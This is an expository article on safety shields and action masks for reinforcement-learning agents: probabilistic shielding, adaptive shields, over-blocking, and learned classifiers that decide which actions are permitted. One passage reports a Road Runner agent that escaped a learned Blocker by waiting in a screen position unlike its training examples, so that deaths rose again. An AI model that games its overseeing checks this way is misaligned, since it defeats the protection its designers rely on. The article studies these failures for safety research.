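In their counterexample, a robot starts in one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has a safe exit and a deadly one, and the designer accepts a total risk of 0.5. A robot that would use the deadly exit in only one of the rooms meets the limit, but one that would use it in both is certain to die. When a robot in the left room heads for the deadly exit, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the right room. Stopping the robot may interfere with an acceptable policy, but allowing the deadly exit in both rooms lets a robot that would use both exceed the limit. No shield can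 therefore guarantee the limit and also leave every acceptable policy alone. When the limit is zero, a classical shield does both.

What a shield can do is let the agent decide where to take its risks. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attach to each state an allowance q, the probability of failure that the agent may still incur. With each action, the agent also chooses the allowance q(s′) it will have in every possible next state. These choices must satisfy

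$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, q(s') \le q(s) \qquad \text{and} \qquad q(s') \ge \beta(s')$$

where β(s′) is an upper estimate of the lowest risk achievable from s′. The first condition stops the agent from creating extra allowance, and the second stops it from promising more safety than is possible.

Suppose the robot starts with an allowance of 0.05 and each bridge on its route carries a 3 percent risk of falling in. A fall counts as certain failure, so its allowance is 1, and the allowance q′ on the far side must satisfy 0.03 × 1 + 0.97 q′ ≤ 0.05. This leaves at most about 0.021, which is not enough for a second bridge. A separate threshold of 0.05 on each action would let the robot cross any number of bridges.

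Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that every policy learned within this shield respects the total limit. The best of these policies comes close to the best safe policy, and the gap shrinks as β becomes more accurate. The method requires a finite model with known probabilities for everything relevant to safety.

Dividing the risk allowance in advance is simpler but can again prevent the agent from crossing the bridge. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) give each step its own limit, and these limits add up to the total. One option is to divide the total equally among the steps of an episode. A total of 0.05 over 100 steps then allows 0.0005 per step, so the shield blocks a single crossing with a risk of 0.03, even though that risk is below the total.

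*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a learned estimate of future cost, so the agent does not need a model. It limits the average discounted cost. In the paper's introductory example, the best policy within the limit takes a costly action half the time, whereas a classical shield would forbid that action completely. If the estimate is wrong by at most Δ, the expected cost can exceed the limit by up to 2Δ/(1 − γ), which is 2 when Δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. The proof that the shield preserves the best policy covers only deterministic environments.

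In tests on six Safety Gymnasium tasks with three random seeds, PROSH mostly stayed within its cost limits of 5 or 10. On one task, where a simple robot had to reach a goal past hazards, it kept its average cost below the limit but received less reward than two methods that exceeded it. The safest method, PPO-Sauté, received almost no reward. One likely reason is that it holds every run to the limit, which rules out policies that meet the limit only on average.

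### How much more such a shield allows

Heck and colleagues also built shields that start strict and later permit more choices. After each episode, their online shield checks the choices the agent proposed and adds each one to the permitted set if the total risk would stay within the limit. It therefore blocks a new risky choice the first time but may allow it in the next episode. They showed that permitting new choices mid-episode could push the total risk over the limit.

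They measured the share of an agent's choices that each shield allowed. The results below are for agents that pursued reward and ignored safety, in a small corridor with slippery squares and a pit, and in a drone delivery task:

| Task | Risk limit | Risk without a shield | Allowed by classical shield | Allowed by online shield | Risk with online shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.05 | 0.125 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0 |
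| Corridor | 0.1 | 0.125 | 2.0% | 20.4% | 0.100 |
| Corridor | 0.2 | 0.125 | 2.0% | 93.6% | 0.125 |
| Drone delivery | 0.2 | 0.240 | 20.7% | 53.8% | 0.160 |

In the third row, the agent already met the limit without any shield, yet the classical shield overrode 98 percent of its choices. The online shield corrected nearly all of this over-blocking. It made no difference with the tightest limit or for an agent that moved at random in the drone task.

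The agents in these tests had finished training, so the results don't show whether an agent would find better policies while learning under such a shield. It might not, because an untrained agent proposes many useless risks, and those the shield permits early can use up the allowance and keep out useful ones later. Heck and colleagues suggest putting another shield in front to screen out poor choices early on.

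### Shields that adapt to data

When a shield blocks an action that looks risky only because data are scarce, the agent never collects the data that would show the action is safe. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, from August 2026, addresses this problem for agents that know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The method estimates a range for each probability, assumes the worst case within that range, and recalculates the shield every 1,000 episodes. As data accumulate, the ranges narrow and the shield can permit more actions.

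Recalculating alone was not enough, because the shield could not distinguish actions known to be risky from actions with too little data. Once the agent had found one acceptable route, it eventually stopped trying new actions. The solution was to let random exploration bypass the shield, which helped the agent find better routes in two of the five test environments but gives up much of the protection. If 5 percent of steps are random, a 100-step episode contains about five unchecked moves.

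The environment called *gravity* shows what over-blocking costs. The agent earns rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well and must not fall in. The results are averages over 100 training runs:

| Shield | Final reward | Chance of an unsafe episode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Calculated from the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Adaptive | 8.27 | 3.9% |

The first drop, of about 10 points, is mostly a result of making the agent safer. The second drop, of nearly 12 points, comes largely from not knowing the probabilities and brings almost no additional safety. Updating the shield more often didn't increase the reward here. The reward fell to −2.32 with updates every 250 episodes and rose to 12.92 with updates every 2,000, though the chance of an unsafe episode also rose in the latter case, to 8.2 percent. In another environment, more frequent updates gave the higher reward.

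Blocking too many actions can even make an agent less safe. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the agent settled early on an imperfect route. Because the shield had more data about that route, it rated it safer than the alternatives and kept the agent on it, even though a safer one may have existed. A shield that used optimistic safety estimates for unfamiliar actions left the agent freer to explore other routes.

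The same pattern appears when an agent learns only from a fixed dataset. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), shielded methods with little data settled on safe policies whose reward was barely above zero. With more data they performed as well as unshielded methods, so the low reward came from the lack of data rather than from shielding itself.

### How to detect over-blocking

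The number of interventions is an ambiguous measure, though a natural first one. A high count can mean that the filter is too strict or that the agent keeps proposing bad actions. A low count is also ambiguous, because an agent that has learned to stay away from the bridge never triggers the rule.

A more telling test is to take runs known to be safe and successful and check which of their actions the filter would have blocked. The designer can record these runs from a human operator, a planning program, or an unfiltered agent in a simulator. A single recorded crossing would reveal the problem with the river rule. A blocked action shows the designer where to look for a loss but does not prove one, because another route may be just as good.

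If the environment is small, the designer can also search it directly. In the version with the longer river, the robot can reach all 26 dry squares when the only rule is to stay out of the water. Under the stricter rule it can reach 8, and the goal is not among them. In larger environments, the designer can instead map how often the agent visits each state. In the adaptive-shielding study, such maps showed that agents under the adaptive shield followed a few narrow paths, while agents with no shield, or with a shield based on the true probabilities, explored more freely around their routes.

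Comparing returns with and without the filter in a simulator also helps, but only if losing good actions would lower the return in that task. The three tasks in the 2024 study are poorly suited to this comparison because any policy that keeps the pole up, stays on the road or flies through the gaps can earn the maximum score. A rule can therefore block a large share of good actions and still leave an optimal one in every state that matters. The filtered agents' high scores are weak evidence of how the same kind of rule would perform in a task with only one good route.

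A better test places the reward close to the danger, as *gravity* does. Rewarding the car for a short lap time would do this in lane keeping, because the rule interferes with the fast inside line through a bend.

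## Can the permissibility function be learned instead of written by hand?

A hand-written rule works from the first step of training, but it contains its designer's mistakes, such as the closed bridge. A *classifier*, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases, could label the actions instead and might avoid those mistakes. But it first needs examples of dangerous actions, which come either from the agent doing harm or from a teacher who must recognise the danger in advance.

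### Labels from the environment

A Type 1 label is available only after the action, but it can still be used to train a Type 2 function. The agent acts, the Type 1 function labels the transition, and a classifier learns to predict that label from the state and action alone. Mazumder et al. trained such a predictor to guide exploration. This suits their aim of faster training, but at the stairwell the agent would have to fall to get each label.

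A Type 1 rule can also use warning signs that come before any harm. In lane keeping, when the car is in the outer half of the road, the rule could give a 0 to any action that moves the car closer to the edge. The car could then collect many examples of bad steering without leaving the road. The designer still has to know the warning sign, so part of the rule remains hand-written.

Some environments supply the labels themselves. Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues (2018), in *Learn What Not to Learn*, trained an agent to play *Zork*, a text adventure in which the player types commands. If the player tries to climb a tree where there is none, the game replies that there are no trees to climb. The agent receives an *elimination signal* of 1 for an error message like this, and 0 if the command made sense.

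Ordinary Q-learning is very slow to learn that such commands are useless. A command that earns nothing and changes nothing is worth γV\*(s), because the agent can still play perfectly from the next step. At γ = 0.99, that is only 1 percent less than the value of the best command. The number of samples needed to detect the difference grows with 1/(1 − γ)⁵, which is 10 billion at γ = 0.99 and about 3,000 at γ = 0.8, the value Zahavy and colleagues used in training. The elimination signal avoids the problem because it identifies a bad command at once.

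Their agent has two networks. One estimates action values, as in deep Q-learning, and the other predicts the elimination signal. A linear model built on the second network's last layer supplies an estimate ê(s,a) and a margin of uncertainty w(s,a), which shrinks as data accumulate. The agent stops considering a command when

$$\hat{e}(s,a) - w(s,a) > \ell$$

with ℓ = 0.6 in the experiments. Suppose the estimate for a command is 0.9. With an uncertainty of 0.4, the left side is 0.5 and the command stays available. Once the uncertainty falls to 0.1, the left side is 0.8 and the agent drops the command, both when it acts and when it computes the maximum in the Q-learning target.

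Zahavy and colleagues proved that, with high probability, this test never eliminates a valid command. They also bounded how often the agent tries an invalid one in a given state:

$$T \le \frac{4\beta}{(u-\ell)^2} + 1$$

Here β sets the width of the uncertainty margin, and u is the lowest average signal of any invalid command. With β = 0.5, as in the experiments, and an error message that always appears (u = 1), the limit is 13 tries. The proof assumes that the signal is a linear function of the features, which is only approximately true for a neural network's features.

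In the full game, the agent trained for a million steps and set records for the time. The maximum score is 350:

| Agent | Available commands | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier agent | About 150 | 13.5 |
| Agent with elimination | 131 | 39 |
| Earlier agent | About 500 | 8.8 |
| Agent with elimination | 1,227 | 16 |

The 131 commands came from a tutorial on how to solve the game, so a person had already eliminated many actions by hand. A smaller quest within *Zork* is a better test of learned elimination. There the agent had 215 commands and did about as well as an agent restricted from the start to 35 relevant ones.

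Thirteen tries are harmless in a text game but dangerous at the top of a stairwell. Safety requires a guarantee that dangerous actions won't be permitted, and this guarantee only protects against blocking acceptable ones. A designer could reverse the test and permit an action only when ê(s,a) + w(s,a) is below the threshold. An untrained agent would then be too uncertain to permit any action, so the designer would have to supply some actions already known to be safe.

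Later researchers have tried to do without an elimination signal. In *No Prior Mask*, Zhong, Yang and Zhao eliminate redundant actions without a mask supplied in advance. This can speed up learning, but a redundant action may be safe, and a dangerous one may not be redundant.

### Learning from rejected actions

Industrial robots and power grids often have a controller that rejects forbidden commands. Seurin, Preux and Pietquin (2019), in *I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that*, used such rejections as training labels. They added a term to the deep Q-learning objective that pushes the estimated value of a rejected action below the values of valid ones. Since the agent doesn't know which other actions are valid, a classifier learns to predict their validity. In a visual grid world and a text game, the agent had fewer actions rejected and learned faster than with standard deep Q-learning.

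The classifier was poor early in training, but its mistakes only led to rejected attempts because the original controller was still in place. The method can therefore make the agent less dependent on a safety filter, but it doesn't replace one.

A learned mask, like the adaptive shield of August 2026, can keep the agent from collecting the data needed to correct the mask's mistakes. *Inapplicable Actions Learning for Knowledge Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) deals with this by having the agent ignore the mask with a fixed probability. In a maze, a probability of 0.75 slowed learning because the agent made too little use of the mask's classifier. The classifier was accurate overall but performed poorly on the action "open" in states the agent had rarely visited. Ignoring the mask is reasonable when a bad action does nothing, but not when the mask is meant to prevent harm.

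### A human who trains a replacement

A human can recognise many dangers before they happen, so the classifier can learn from examples in which no harm occurs. In 2017, Saunders and colleagues tested this on three Atari games, with two of the researchers as overseers. They defined a catastrophe as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in *Pong*, shooting one's own barriers in *Space Invaders*, and losing a life on the first level of *Road Runner*.

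Training had three stages:

1. For about 4.5 hours, a human watched a slowed-down game and blocked every catastrophic action. The agent received a penalty for each blocked attempt.
2. A neural network, the *Blocker*, learned to imitate the human's decisions.
3. The Blocker took over, and the agent trained at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When a human and then the Blocker oversaw them, they caused none in *Pong* or *Space Invaders* and still played well. The *Pong* Blocker also stopped every catastrophic action that other agents attempted, including one previously trained with rewards for entering the forbidden zone. In *Road Runner*, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, which is still about 100 deaths per million frames.

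In *Road Runner*, agents can learn to die at a moment that lets them replay part of the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual form of this trick for 16 million frames. The agent then learned to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, a position that looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, and deaths rose almost to the level seen without oversight. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the network, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

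A player could avert every catastrophe in these tests at the last moment. The overseer didn't have to foresee a crash that becomes unavoidable hundreds of frames before it happens, as with the braking car, so the results don't show that a Blocker can learn to look that far ahead.

The human's time is the other limit. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

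where t_human is the time per observation, ρ the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N_cat the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In *Pong*, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent that careful would take about 110 days.

Later work reduces the labelling. *When to Ask for Help* concerns states that the agent cannot get out of by itself. Once the agent is stuck it stays stuck, so a human can find the step where this happened by binary search, which takes about 10 questions for a run of 1,000 steps. The agent then trains a classifier on the answers and uses it to request help in advance, but it still has to get stuck to produce the first examples.

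Most systems that combine human takeovers with reinforcement learning still need a person to watch the machine, decide when to step in, and correct it, according to *UniIntervene++* (2026). The paper's method gives these jobs to a second agent that learns alongside the first, though a human can still take over as a safety backup.

### What a 1 percent miss rate means

Suppose a classifier misses 1 percent of dangerous actions and the agent proposes 10,000 of them during training. If the misses are independent, about 100 dangerous actions get through, and the chance of at least one miss passes 50 percent after 69 dangerous proposals.

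The designer can lower the threshold at which the classifier blocks an action, but it will then block more safe actions too. Suppose the classifier gives each action a danger score. Safe actions have an average score of 0 and dangerous ones an average of 4, and both vary around their averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The filter blocks every action above the threshold:

| Threshold | Dangerous actions missed, of 10,000 | Chance of no misses | Safe actions blocked |
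|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67 | 100 | Almost 0 | 5% |
| 0.91 | 10 | 0.005% | 18% |
| 0.28 | 1 | 37% | 39% |
| −0.27 | 0.1 on average | 90% | 60% |

Cutting the number of missed dangerous actions from 100 to 1 makes the filter block about eight times as many safe actions. To reduce both errors, the designer needs a classifier that better separates safe actions from dangerous ones, which usually takes more or better examples.

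Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the agent can learn the task. This is cautious at first, but the designer has to know when to stop, and the agent's success at learning doesn't show how many dangers the higher threshold will miss.

A very low miss rate is also hard to verify. A 95 percent chance of no misses in 10,000 proposals requires a miss rate of about 1 in 195,000. A tester would need about 580,000 independent dangerous examples, with no misses, to confirm such a rate with 95 percent confidence. If a classifier catches all of 120 test examples, its true miss rate could still be as high as 2.5 percent.

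The dangerous actions that a learned classifier mistakenly permits aren't independent errors. A fixed classifier gives the same answer every time it sees the same state and action, so a 1 percent miss rate may mean that it always fails in 1 percent of dangerous situations. The agent may rarely return to those situations if they are unrewarding, but if they earn points, as in the corner of *Road Runner*, it will learn to seek them out. The miss rate on the test examples will then be a poor predictor of the damage.

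### Written conditions and learned perception

A designer can often state a rule but not write a program that recognises when it applies. For example, "Don't drive forward if there is a stairwell ahead" is easy to write, but the robot's camera supplies only pixels. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026) combines a written rule with a learned way of recognising when it applies.

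The designer provides two kinds of knowledge. *Preconditions* state when an action is allowed. In Sudoku, for example, a number may go in a cell only if it isn't already in that row or column. *Domain constraints* state what can never be true, such as a cell containing both a 1 and a 2. A neural network learns to predict from an image which statements about the board are true. The software builds the constraints into the structure of the model, so the model gives impossible combinations a probability of exactly 0.

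After each move, the agent learns only whether the move broke a constraint, so nobody has to label what is in each cell. To estimate the probability that the move's precondition held, the model adds up the probabilities of all board descriptions in which it does. Training adjusts the network to bring this estimate closer to the observed result. When the agent acts, it takes the most likely description of the board and masks every move whose precondition is false in that description.

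Han and colleagues compared their method with PPO and with PLPG, another method that learns a mask. The table gives the share of training episodes with at least one violation:

| Task | PPO | PLPG | Neuro-symbolic mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 5 × 5 | 100% | 18.3% | 4.3% |
| Placing ten queens so that none attack each other | 100% | 98.2% | 1.5% |
| Sudoku from images, 2 × 2 | 60.0% | 16.1% | 6.1% |
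| Sudoku from images, 5 × 5 | 100% | 53.7% | 2.5% |

The preconditions help partly because they let the agent learn more from each mistake. When Han and colleagues trained agents on a single bad move, their agent became less likely to make that move and three related ones. With a cost-based version of PPO, only the original move became less likely. Replacing the structured model with an ordinary neural network made performance highly unstable.

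Violations were most frequent early on, before the network had learned to interpret the board. They do no harm in a puzzle, but a robot that learned to recognise stairwells from its own falls would have to fall first, as a Type 1 learner would, though it might need fewer falls.

The mask also doesn't account for the model's uncertainty. If the model assigns a probability of 51 percent to a clear floor and 49 percent to a stairwell, the mask uses only the more likely description and allows the robot to drive forward. For safety, the designer could instead require the estimated probability that the precondition holds, which the method already computes during training, to exceed a threshold such as 99 percent. That would bring back the trade-off between missed dangers and over-blocking.

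The method still depends on correct preconditions. Han and colleagues leave the case of unknown or incorrect constraints for future work.

### Starting with a small written rule

A designer can use a short written rule from the first step and add a learned one later. The simplest combination blocks an action if either of them does:

$$\varphi(s,a) = \varphi_{\text{written}}(s,a) \times \varphi_{\text{learned}}(s,a)$$

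If the written rule catches 90 percent of 10,000 dangerous proposals, 1,000 remain. A trained classifier that misses 1 percent of those lets 10 through, instead of the 100 it would miss if used alone. This assumes the classifier does equally well on the remaining cases. That may be optimistic, because the designer probably left them out of the rule for being unusual or hard to describe.

The written rule also makes those cases harder to learn. Suppose an overseer needs 120 examples of danger outside the rule, and the agent proposes dangerous actions as often as in *Pong*. If the rule already covers nine tenths of those proposals, only one observation in 1,660 provides a needed example, so the overseer has to watch for 44 hours instead of 4.4. Meanwhile, the rule protects the agent only against the dangers it lists. Starting some simulator episodes close to the uncovered dangers would help.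 Saunders and colleagues similarly suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early, or calling the human back only when the agent reaches an unfamiliar region.

The written rule could also supply the training labels. Zahavy and colleagues propose writing rules for some states and training a network to extend them to others. Labeling this way causes no harm, because software can apply the rule to any state and action without carrying out the action. But the cart-pole rule gives every push a 1 when the pole tilts by less than 3 degrees, because the designer listed nothing there. A classifier that treats those labels as proof of safety will learn to allow every push below 3 degrees, as the rule already does, and won't extend the rule. The designer would have to mark such cases as unknown and get their labels from another source, such as a human or simulated recoveries.

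A network trained on the rule's labels also learns the rule's mistakes. In lane keeping, it would learn to block correct steering on bends. The combined filter can't fix this either, because multiplying by a second label can only block more actions.

### Automatic construction

Politowicz and colleagues leave automatic shield construction to future work and suggest using supervised learning to classify states as safe or unsafe, as with Type 1 labels. In a broad sense, Saunders and colleagues had done this seven years earlier. Their Blocker takes a state and an action and outputs whether to block the action, which makes it a learned Type 2 permissibility function. It covers only safety, not wasted effort, and needs human labels.

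Other methods rely less on a human teacher. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* derives the shield from harm that has already occurred. Nikonova, Xue and Renz, in *Efficient Open-world Reinforcement Learning via Knowledge Distillation and Autonomous Rule Discovery*, infer rules from the agent's earlier observations and use them to avoid potentially dangerous situations in states the agent hasn't seen. Their method comes closer to automating the designer's job, because it outputs a set of rules.

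Discovered rules may also be easier to check than a classifier, because a person can read a rule such as "push right if the pole is falling right" and notice if the direction is wrong. With a neural network, the same error would show up only in testing.
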